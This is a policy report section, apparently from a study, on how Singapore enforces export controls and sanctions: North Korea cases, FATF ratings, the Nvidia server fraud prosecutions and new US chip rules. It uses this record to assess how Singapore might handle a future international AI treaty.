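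The critic may be right about the UN resolutions, but the court had to decide whether a company was guilty of a specific crime. The wording of the rule came largely from a 2009 Security Council resolution, which diplomats wrote for governments. A lawyer who advised the court pointed out that a different regulation already banned trade in conventional arms with North Korea. If Singapore copied a broad phrase from an AI treaty about "contributing to" forbidden AI work into its criminal law, a judge might likewise read it more narrowly than the negotiators intended.

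### Thirty convictions over North Korea

Singapore tightened its rules soon after the appeal. Since 8 November 2017 it has banned all commercial trade with North Korea, including goods that only pass through its port. *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes, notes that this goes beyond what the UN resolutions require. A total ban is easier to enforce than a partial one because officers do not have to decide whether a crate of drinks counts as a luxury good.

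From 2020 to mid-2025, Singapore convicted 22 people and eight companies in cases linked to North Korea. The following count is based on FATF's list of the cases, with fines in Singapore dollars.

| Offence | People and companies | Longest prison term | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the UN sanctions regulations | 19 | 12 months and 3 weeks | $311,000 |
| Breaking the trade ban only | 4 | 5 weeks | $30,000 |
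| Falsifying accounts, forgery or obstructing justice | 7 | 9 months | $210,000 |

Most of the goods had nothing to do with weapons. Traders sold wine, spirits, perfume, watches and musical instruments, which UN sanctions ban as luxuries. They also sold soft drinks such as strawberry milk, which fell under Singapore's own ban. People jailed for supplying such goods served between eight days and two months.

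The oil cases were more serious, because fuel keeps an army and an economy running. In 2025 a director received the longest sentence in the table for paying for refined petroleum that he knew would go to North Korea. Other oil investigations stalled. Three men rewrote or destroyed evidence after officials asked for the records of a tanker suspected of transferring fuel to North Korean ships. They went to prison for six to nine months for obstructing justice, not for breaking sanctions. A director of Yuk Tung Energy, an oil trader under UN sanctions, was also punished for obstruction rather than sanctions offences, after he got rid of a computer.

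The list suggests that Singapore is willing to prosecute its own citizens and companies year after year. It is weaker evidence that officers catch weapons-related cargo, because no case on it involves a controlled component for a nuclear or missile programme. Such cargo may rarely pass through Singapore, or officers may miss it.

Some of the leads came from abroad. The Yuk Tung Energy investigation began with intelligence from a foreign government. In another case, the UN Panel of Experts alleged that a Singaporean had shipped vodka to North Korea. In 2020 Singapore's financial regulator traced a network of suspicious payments involving him and found that he seemed to be using an alias to get past the banks' checks. Customs later charged him. The regulator told some of the banks to check customers against names in the panel's reports as well as the official sanctions lists. The panel no longer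 provides leads, because a Russian veto in March 2024 ended its mandate.

### Outside ratings

FATF's evaluation is the most detailed outside judgement. Assessors from other governments review a country's laws, visit its agencies and companies, and rate how well the system works in 11 areas as high, substantial, moderate or low. They visited Singapore in July 2025. They rated its law on proliferation financing "largely compliant", the second-best grade, but rated the law's effectiveness "moderate". The effectiveness rating was "substantial" in 2016, according to *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026).

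The assessors praised the way Singapore's agencies work together. The committee that oversees export controls held 21 extra meetings in 2024 to deal with particular issues. Their criticisms mostly concerned results:

- Banks and other firms filed about 1,900 reports of suspicious activity linked to proliferation from 2020 to 2024, 732 of them about North Korea. Yet Singapore froze assets in only one case, worth S$22.3 million, and the assessors thought it unlikely that there was nothing else to freeze.
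- Nobody was prosecuted for breaching the asset freeze itself. When a bank closed accounts belonging to two directors of Yuk Tung Energy and released about S$39,000 to them, the regulator fined it S$200,000.
- Supervisors carried out only 26 examinations of banks in five years that are known to have covered these sanctions, compared with 995 of dealers in precious stones and metals. Banks also had more than 2,000 narrower checks, but Singapore could not show how many of them dealt with proliferation.
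- Several private companies in Singapore register ships on behalf of countries such as Liberia and the Marshall Islands. The ones that the assessors met knew very little about their duties under the sanctions.

The lower rating may not mean that Singapore's performance got worse. FATF widened its standards on proliferation in 2020 and now puts more weight on results, and all 30 convictions came after the 2016 evaluation. The rating also covers financial sanctions, not customs work, so it is weak evidence of how often customs officers inspect the right containers.

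*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard et al., 2024) scored the trade controls of 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators. The indicators cover international commitments, legislation, the ability to detect sensitive trade, action against proliferation financing, and enforcement. Out of a possible 1,300 points, the average score was 579 and the highest was 1,083. The index also compares countries of transhipment concern with one another, since they face different problems from countries that make sensitive goods.

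Like Singapore, many countries have good laws but weaker results. On average, countries earned 63 per cent of the index's available points for legislation, but only 42 per cent for enforcement and 30 per cent for preventing proliferation financing. Albright and colleagues also find that countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group often have far weaker controls, or none at all, and that even members vary widely in how well they enforce theirs. Singapore has a full set of control lists, so it is better prepared than most non-members. But the index scores the quality of a country's system, not the amount of illegal cargo the system misses, which nobody can count.

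### Lenient, or just busy?

FATF's assessors found that Singapore's penalties in the North Korea cases did not match the seriousness of the offences and would not deter others. They also thought the government's own risk assessment played down the danger of proliferation financing (PF), for example by describing cryptocurrency firms as "exposed to some PF risks" even though it named the misuse of virtual assets as a key threat.

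Singapore replies that any open economy attracts abuse and that its measures have to be proportionate. Sun quotes a joint statement in which Singapore's agencies promised to study the recommendations and adopt them "in a risk-proportionate manner". The Ministry of Finance's *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* stresses the parts of the evaluation that went well. The scale of the port's trade supports the argument. Singapore handled a record 41.12 million container units in 2024, according to The Straits Times, and nearly all of the goods in them were legal.

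The volume of goods justifies relying on intelligence instead of searching every container. It doesn't justify light sentences, because by sentencing the authorities have already found the cargo, identified the seller and proved the case. It also doesn't explain why shipping registries received so little guidance until recently. The critics have the better argument on both points, though prosecutors have sometimes sought heavier sentences, as when they appealed in *Public Prosecutor v Sindok Trading Pte Ltd* (2022), a Singapore High Court case over luxury goods.

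Under an AI agreement, Singapore's most likely weakness would be policing cargo in transit. It could probably add chips to its control list within about a year and prosecute a local dealer who broke the rules. But it would depend largely on a tip from another government to find chips that a foreign seller had mislabelled, in a container due to leave the same week it arrived.

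## Does Singapore restrict trade when the UN does not require it?

In September 2009 the US Embassy in Singapore sent Washington a confidential cable on the country's arms control policy, *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference 2010*, which WikiLeaks later published. The cable concluded that Singapore fully implemented Security Council resolutions but was "sometimes less forward leaning" without a UN mandate. It also found Singapore reluctant to join some voluntary programmes because of worries about staff and resources.

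The embassy was an interested party whose job included persuading Singapore to do more, so it compared Singapore's conduct with what Washington wanted. But the diplomats were writing for colleagues and had little reason to flatter or embarrass Singapore, and their judgement can be checked against later cases.

### "Reasonable grounds"

The embassy's most specific complaint concerned resolution 1874, which the Security Council adopted in June 2009 after North Korea's second nuclear test. The resolution called on states to inspect North Korean cargo, and barred them from refuelling North Korean ships, if they had "reasonable grounds" to believe that banned goods were on board. It did not define "reasonable grounds". The embassy said Singapore took a legalistic view and set a high bar for the intelligence it would act on.

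Another cable from the US Embassy in Singapore (2009) reports that Bilahari Kausikan, a senior foreign ministry official, asked for detailed and credible intelligence about any suspect ship. He doubted that American intelligence would meet that standard, given what the Americans had supplied in the past. His caution was reasonable, since American intelligence on Iraq's weapons had proved badly wrong six years earlier. It also suited Singapore's commercial interests as the world's largest ship-refuelling port.

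Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016) cited the conviction of Chinpo Shipping as proof that Singapore takes "firm and decisive action when faced with reasonable grounds for suspicion". The example is weak because Panama had already found the weapons and the High Court later overturned the sanctions conviction.

The embassy meant the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary programme that the United States and Russia launched in 2006. In April 2009 diplomats from both countries, Japan and Australia jointly urged Singapore to endorse it. According to a cable from the US Embassy in Singapore (2009), six Singapore agencies came to the meeting, worried about the extra work and asked what Singapore would get in return, such as "real-time" intelligence. In February 2010 the US State Department, in *GICNT*, told the embassy to seek an endorsement before that April's nuclear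 security summit. Singapore appears to have joined later, which would make this a delay rather than a refusal.

### Radio parts for Iran

In October 2011, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment about 6,000 radio modules that a company in Minnesota had sold to buyers in Singapore. The buyers allegedly named Singapore as the final destination and then sent the modules to Iran. American forces later found at least 16 of them in unexploded roadside bombs in Iraq. Singapore police arrested four Singaporeans at Washington's request.

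A Singapore court hearing an extradition request decides whether the alleged conduct would also be a crime in Singapore, among other things, but not whether the accused are guilty. The requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries was a problem for the Americans, because the UN sanctions on Iran covered nuclear and missile goods while the American embargo covered nearly all trade. In February 2012 a district judge refused to extradite two of the four accused. The judge approved the extradition of the other two over a separate scheme involving military antennas, but the High Court released them later that year.

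Weak evidence was probably not the reason, since one of the four later pleaded guilty in the United States and received a 40-month sentence. Indonesia had arrested him in 2014, after he travelled there, and extradited him. Singapore's police and government lawyers had cooperated with the American request, but its courts would not treat a breach of the American embargo as a Singapore crime.

Singapore's *National Statement* (2016) to that year's nuclear security summit says the country "fully implemented" the UN resolutions on Iran, which matches the distinction the embassy had drawn. Singapore also adjusted to American pressure where its own businesses stood to lose. In June 2012 the United States exempted it from new banking sanctions because it had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil.

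### Russia in 2022

Singapore's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest evidence against the embassy's judgement. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion, so the UN imposed no sanctions. Singapore imposed its own, and was the only ASEAN country to do so.

The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament on 28 February 2022 that Singapore had rarely imposed sanctions without a binding Security Council decision. He said the gravity of Russia's attack on Ukraine and Russia's veto in the Council justified an exception, and that Singapore would act with like-minded countries. He also argued that small states could not be safe if large ones invaded their neighbours at will.

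The measures, which the government announced on 5 March, had two main parts:

- **Exports.** Singapore would refuse every permit to send Russia anything on its military list, or anything in the electronics, computer, and telecommunications and information security categories of its dual-use list.
- **Finance.** Banks in Singapore could not deal with four named Russian banks or help the Russian government and central bank raise new money.

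Russia put Singapore on its list of "unfriendly" states within days. The economic cost was modest, because Russia was a small trading partner and Singapore did not ban imports of Russian oil, which matter more to its refiners and fuel traders. Officials could also impose the controls quickly under the existing export law, since they only had to refuse permits that exporters already needed.

In 2022 Singapore took a strong public position that its neighbours did not share, although the embassy had predicted it would avoid doing so. The case was unusual because Singapore saw a threat to the principle that protects its existence. A government could come to see advanced AI as the same kind of threat, but Singapore would have to see it that way before taking a similar position.

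### Servers bound for somewhere else

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro build them into servers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model, and American lawmakers asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore.

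Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip that servers were going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the tip did not come from any foreign government. American pressure may still have made officials more willing to act on it. Police and customs officers carried out raids in February 2025, and police arrested nine people. The Edge Singapore reports that 22 individuals and companies were under investigation.

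| Date of charges | Accused | Main accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia group, and the controller of a firm called Luxuriate Your Life | fraud in buying servers |
| 2 April 2026 | Aperia's chief financial officer | fraud |
| 1 and 6 July 2026 | the same four people, three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | more fraud charges; also money laundering for the three Aperia officers and fraudulent trading for the fourth person |
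| 13 November 2026 | an officer of two firms that bought servers from Aperia | 41 charges of acquiring the benefits of crime |

The alleged fraud ran from November 2023 to February 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) states that the Aperia officers told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The controller of Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Super Micro that his firm would keep its servers and lease them out.

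Prosecutors told the court in March 2025 that the case involved $390 million of transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). Police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say Aperia's chief executive bought partly with the proceeds.

The November charges concern 917 servers, which the two firms bought from Aperia in 41 transactions. These charges brought the total Singapore had charged to five people and six companies. All the charges are still allegations, nearly two years after the first arrests. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the authorities say the servers most likely contain items under American export control, and that preliminary findings trace them as far as Malaysia.

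### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore does not prosecute anyone for breaking American export rules, so its prosecutors have relied on a lie that the American rules made necessary.

A server maker that sells restricted chips risks breaking American law if it doesn't know who will use them, so it asks the buyer to name the end user and promise not to pass the servers on. According to the charge sheets cited in Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the accused falsely promised that the servers would go only to authorised recipients. Such a lie is fraud under Singapore's Penal Code, whatever the goods. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* reports that Shanmugam also said in March 2025 that a false statement made in Singapore about the servers' destination breaks Singapore law.

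If prosecutors charge fraud, they can show that the named end user was false without proving that a particular server reached China. The maximum prison term for fraud is 20 years, compared with two years for a first offence under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Prosecutors can also use money-laundering law against later buyers who had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers came from a crime. The fraud offence came into force in 2020, so it was not available when the radio modules passed through Singapore.

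But the law protects the supplier from deception and does not protect the export control itself. A dealer who told the supplier the truth, or bought second-hand servers without making any promise, could send the servers to China without committing this offence. The method also depends on the American rules, because without them the supplier would have less reason to ask who the end user is. Singapore therefore helps enforce the American controls only when someone lies to get around them.

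Ministers have stated this position consistently. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore would investigate a company that used "deceptive or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that applied to it. Shanmugam said the next month that Singapore would enforce "multilateral agreed-upon" regimes, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025). In April 2026 he told Parliament that Singapore investigates only breaches of its own laws but expects companies to take other countries' controls into account, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026).

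### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

In its accounts, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its 2025 global revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but Singapore used only about 1 per cent of the chips, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

The difference arises because a multinational can have its Singapore office pay for servers that ship directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in another country. Nvidia records the sale under Singapore because the invoice goes there. Tan told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and that large companies and the government were the main users.

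The billing figures are therefore not evidence of smuggling on that scale, but they do show how little of this trade Singapore can control at its port. Customs officers cannot inspect servers that never enter the country, and its brokering rules cover arms and missiles but not computer chips. To control these sales, the government would need a law that applied to the companies placing the orders.

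### Megaspeed

The investigation of another Singapore company, Megaspeed International, shows how much such cases depend on foreign evidence. Megaspeed provides cloud computing and AI infrastructure. American officials suspect it helped Chinese customers obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

American and Singaporean officials each began investigating Megaspeed without telling the other. The American investigation started in 2024, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore began its own in February 2025 and learned of the American interest only on 24 June, when American export control officers, with the company's consent, checked its goods and documents in Singapore. Singapore police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, the same day and impounded her passport.

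The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. To find out, police needed records from the American supplier, Super Micro, and from the destination countries. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang*, reports that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI brought little help.

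In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six people besides Huang, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

The ministry published this account after the case had become a scandal in the United States, so it had reason to shift some of the blame. Still, the complaint is specific and similar to Kausikan's in 2009. He doubted the quality of American intelligence, and his successors say that much of the information they asked for never came. American officials could reply that Singapore let a central figure leave. On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, so they now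 need licences for American technology and will probably not get them.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded the next day that Singapore would not enforce the American controls itself but was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to the journalist Wong (2026) in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The prime minister had already said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there. This offer goes further than Singapore's record in the PSI would suggest, since it never gave the United States advance permission to board its ships. The offer's effect will depend on the details, especially whether a company can refuse a check.

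### No chip controls of its own

Singapore does not appear to have added its own controls aimed at advanced AI chips by late November 2026. In its statements that month, the government offered American officials information and access but did not announce a new permit requirement. Singapore's control list has long covered computers above a certain speed, and a few AI servers may exceed that limit. But the limit is based on speed at 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses much shorter numbers, so it is a poor measure of a machine's usefulness for AI.

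Malaysia went further in July 2025, when it began to require a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. The usual commercial objection to new controls in Singapore, that they would send business to Malaysian ports, is therefore weaker for these chips than for most other goods.

Meanwhile the United States has tightened its own controls on Singapore. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes two main changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

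The first concerns remote access, which lets a Chinese company rent time on a chip in a foreign data centre without importing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

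The threshold is a combined 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Connected data centres are counted together, and computing that a Chinese company obtains through a third party also counts. Some commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

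The second change affects Singapore even when no Chinese customer is involved. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. If the recipient is an American company or has an American parent, the supplier must report the sale but does not need a licence. Suppliers already needed a licence to sell to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out.

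The effects differ by the owner and customers of a data centre:

| Data centre in Singapore | Licence for new advanced chips |
|---|---|
| American-owned, without large Chinese customers | not under the new country rule, but the supplier must report |
| Singapore-owned, without large Chinese customers | newly required |
| Any owner, renting computing above the threshold to Chinese companies | required under the remote-access rule |
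| Chinese-owned | already required |

The rule therefore favours American cloud companies over Singapore's own. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end the region's data centre boom. It is too early to tell whether it will, because that depends on how readily Washington grants licences. Lawrence Wong thought Singapore could manage any loss of transhipment and was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in the country. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that ministries were consulting affected businesses and American officials. On 17 November, Singapore and the United States agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

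Singapore now has a commercial reason to police chips more strictly, since its own companies could lose supplies if it does not.

### Which restrictions Singapore accepts

Singapore has often restricted trade without a Security Council order, so the embassy's judgement in 2009 was too simple. Singapore copies the control lists of supplier groups that have no UN authority, and its total ban on trade with North Korea goes beyond what the UN requires.

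Singapore also has a policy of blocking arms transfers to Myanmar, although the Security Council has not imposed an arms embargo on the country. In 2023 Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported that companies based in Singapore had become a major source of supplies for Myanmar's army. Singapore investigated, and in 2024 Andrews reported that these shipments had fallen in a year from about US$110 million to about US$10 million. This is unusually direct evidence that Singapore can reduce a trade when it tries, although it took an outsider's report to expose the problem.

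| Restriction | Security Council decision | International support | Singapore's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier groups' control lists | none | dozens of states | adopted in law |
| Trade with North Korea | partial ban | all UN members for the partial ban | total ban |
| American embargo on Iran | narrower sanctions | mainly the United States and its allies | enforced the UN sanctions; refused extradition |
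| Measures against Russia | vetoed | dozens of states | selected export and financial controls |
| Arms for Myanmar | no embargo | a General Assembly majority | blocks transfers |
| American controls on AI chips | none | the United States and a few allies | does not enforce them; prosecutes fraud and helps with checks |

The number of countries behind a restriction explains most of these responses better than UN involvement. Singapore usually enforces rules that many governments support and leaves a country that acts alone to enforce its own rules. Singapore's total ban on trade with North Korea is an exception, but UN sanctions had already stopped most of that trade.

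A binding AI agreement with broad membership would count as multilateral, which is Singapore's test for enforcing a control, even without the Security Council. It is harder to predict whether Singapore would enforce an agreement among the United States and a few chip-making allies, because it has not said how many countries make a control multilateral. The examples in the table involve either a handful of countries or several dozen, with none in between.

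## What has Singapore said and signed on international AI rules?

Singapore has signed several declarations on AI but no treaty that limits AI. In February 2026 its ministers stressed research and shared tests. But by late September the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wanted governments to consider a UN convention, and Singapore had joined a call for binding oversight of the most advanced models.

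### Why a country that buys AI wants rules

Singapore will mostly use AI models that companies in other countries build. Its minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, often compares this with air travel. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), she said Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but still has to care how safely manufacturers build aircraft, because millions of people pass through its airport.

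The government also has an economic reason to promote AI safety. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, told AI safety researchers in May that resource-constrained countries like Singapore "can least afford to disregard AI". Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors, so it hopes to attract companies and researchers as a place that uses AI carefully. Teo called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition".

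Teo also worried that a few companies and countries hold most of the advanced technology. If one of their systems fails, a government that bought it may not be able to find out why. She argued that small countries cannot steer AI development individually, but together they can influence international norms and standards.

Teo was speaking to an audience that wanted to hear about safety, but her argument rests on Singapore's own interests, which makes it more credible. As a buyer of AI, Singapore would benefit from common tests and more openness from AI companies, but it would lose something if a limit delayed better models. Teo also warned in February that badly targeted rules could slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection. At the same event she doubted that a country could make itself secure by keeping all its AI within its own borders.

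### Shared tests and incident reports

For most of the year, ministers focused on making different countries' rules work together. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*, Teo (2026) said governments largely agreed on principles such as transparency and fairness but had trouble putting them into practice. She asked for standard evaluation methods that would work under different national rules. She saw the UN's particular value in its "legitimacy and inclusiveness" as AI initiatives multiplied.

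Singapore takes part in joint tests with an international network of government AI institutes, and it hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. It also chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which is looking into common safety benchmarks for the region.

Minister Josephine Teo told the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July that Singapore was working with ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, on a common way to test generative AI (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). Companies can usually choose whether to follow such standards. But a treaty that required tests would need an agreed method, and Singapore would already know this one well.

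By September, ministers were talking more about AI's risks. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports Teo's view that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, which no country could create alone. A week later, her deputy, Tan Kiat How, said countries could agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication despite their different approaches to regulation (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

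Prime Minister Lawrence Wong turned one of these ideas into a proposal on 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he suggested a trial system for countries and companies to learn from each other's serious AI failures.

The proposal fits Singapore's record in the Proliferation Security Initiative, where it volunteered early for a practical exercise without giving up any legal rights. An incident-reporting pilot would also place little burden on Singapore, because most serious failures of advanced models would probably happen at companies based elsewhere.

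### A convention, but no halt

In September 2025 Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that AI "requires guardrails so that it can be harnessed responsibly" (United Nations, 2025). *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he was much more specific a year later, urging countries to "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He added that the world might need a body to do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology and the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications.

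Balakrishnan asked countries to explore a UN convention on AI but did not present a draft, so the headline of IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) slightly overstates his position. According to the article, he asked at the Asia Society in New York, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" He cited the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea, which he said were hard to negotiate but worth the effort.

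A framework convention usually sets principles and creates institutions first, and leaves the more demanding duties to later agreements. The UN climate convention of 1992 worked this way. The United States joined it but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets. Singapore could likewise join an AI framework convention, take on few duties at first, and decide years later whether to accept limits.

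The declaration Singapore joined that week goes further. Finland and Norway led it, and more than 20 countries and the EU signed. According to Garekar, it calls for binding international government oversight of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, instead of self-regulation by companies. The declaration is not binding, but it is the clearest sign so far that Singapore accepts the idea of legal duties on AI.

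However, Singapore also backed the TPNW negotiations and then did not sign the treaty. Its support for exploring an AI convention is therefore good evidence that it would attend the negotiations, but weaker evidence that it would sign.

Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. That argument is about feasibility, and it could change if the two powers agreed to stop. But at the Asia Society he objected to the idea itself, saying, "I'm not a believer in putting a halt to AI development."

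He objected even though he took the dangers seriously. In the same discussion, he called loss of control "a very real risk" and said that anyone who claims absolute control of the kill switch, even an AI's creator, "is fooling you". He proposed building safeguards while the technology advances. In the General Assembly, he asked for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong.

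| Idea | Singapore's public position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt to AI development | the foreign minister opposes it |
| International incident reporting | the prime minister proposed a pilot |
| New international body for AI | the foreign minister says one may be needed |
| UN framework convention | willing to explore it |
| Binding government oversight of frontier models | signed a declaration that calls for it |
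| Legal cap on computing power or capabilities | apparently none |

No minister appears to have endorsed or rejected a treaty that would cap how large or capable a model may become. This silence is not refusal, because governments have no draft to respond to and a small state gains little by taking sides before the large ones do. Still, a minister who opposes a halt would probably resist a cap low enough to have the same effect.

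The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets binding rules on AI in general. Singapore has not signed it and was not eligible to. Only the Council's members, the EU and the outside countries that helped to negotiate the text, such as Japan and the United States, may sign. Other countries need an invitation, which the Council can issue only after the treaty takes effect. Singapore's absence is therefore not a sign of reluctance. Signing would also reveal little about a country's willingness to accept restraint, because the treaty does not limit how powerful a model can be and does not cover national defence.

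### Two camps, two offers

The United States and China have each invited Singapore to join an AI grouping. Singapore accepted the American offer at the grouping's first summit. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) reports that Singapore, represented in Washington by a senior civil servant, signed the non-binding declaration with six other countries in December 2025. The signatories said they would work together on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models.

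China's offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts see it as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements. Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, was not among the 29 founders.

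| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | United States | China |
| Date of founding text | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Legal form | non-binding declaration | agreement that creates an international organisation |
| First signatories | 7, including Japan, South Korea and Britain | 29, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia |
| Main subject | secure supply chains and investment | AI cooperation and global governance |
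| ASEAN members in September 2026 | the Philippines, Singapore | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
| Singapore's position | signed | considering an invitation |

Neither grouping asks its members to limit AI development. Singapore's signature on the Pax Silica Declaration shows that it wants access to American technology and a place in the supply chain, but gives almost no evidence of how it views such limits.

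The two offers may be incompatible. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter in which the United States warned its partners that they could not also join China's framework. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reports that any country that did so would lose its place in the American coalition. The letter was meant for 35 countries that had signed either the Pax Silica Declaration or a related statement, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups.

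Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) confirmed the Chinese invitation in a reply to Parliament on 9 September. It said ASEAN had no common position on either grouping, so Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its other ties with China and other AI initiatives. The ministry said its decision on any initiative depends on the initiative's aims, areas of common interest, fit with existing commitments and "Singapore's overall interests". These criteria are broad enough to justify accepting or declining. Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

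A Taiwanese news report, Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織* (2026), gives arguments for and against joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thought membership could give Singapore more say over AI standards if WAICO proved effective and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy said membership could bring in technology that Singapore cannot develop itself and make the country less dependent on the United States and its partners. The report also warns of American technology sanctions.

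The risk on the American side looks larger for now, because Singapore is still negotiating with Washington over access to advanced chips under November's licence rule. Singapore has little reason to join WAICO during those talks, and it can keep considering the invitation for as long as China leaves it open. Singapore's absence from the TPNW supports the view that it avoids agreements Washington opposes. If it joined WAICO despite a direct American warning, that would be strong evidence against this view.

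A UN convention would spare Singapore this choice. AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan argued bilateral and regional deals can complement universal rules but cannot replace them. He supported smaller agreements that add members over time where countries cannot yet reach a wide one, and gave two Asia-Pacific trade pacts as examples. Singapore might therefore accept an AI agreement among a small group of countries if others could join later. It would find an agreement designed to keep China out much harder to accept.

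### Military AI

Governments have moved closer to binding rules on autonomous weapons than on any other use of AI. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new agreement. Singapore stayed outside the convention for decades after it took effect in 1983, so its votes in the UN General Assembly are a better guide to its views.

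In December 2023 Singapore voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed 152 to 4. In it, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to deal with the problems these weapons raise and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The resolution did not open treaty negotiations, so a state could vote for it without supporting a ban or any other binding agreement.

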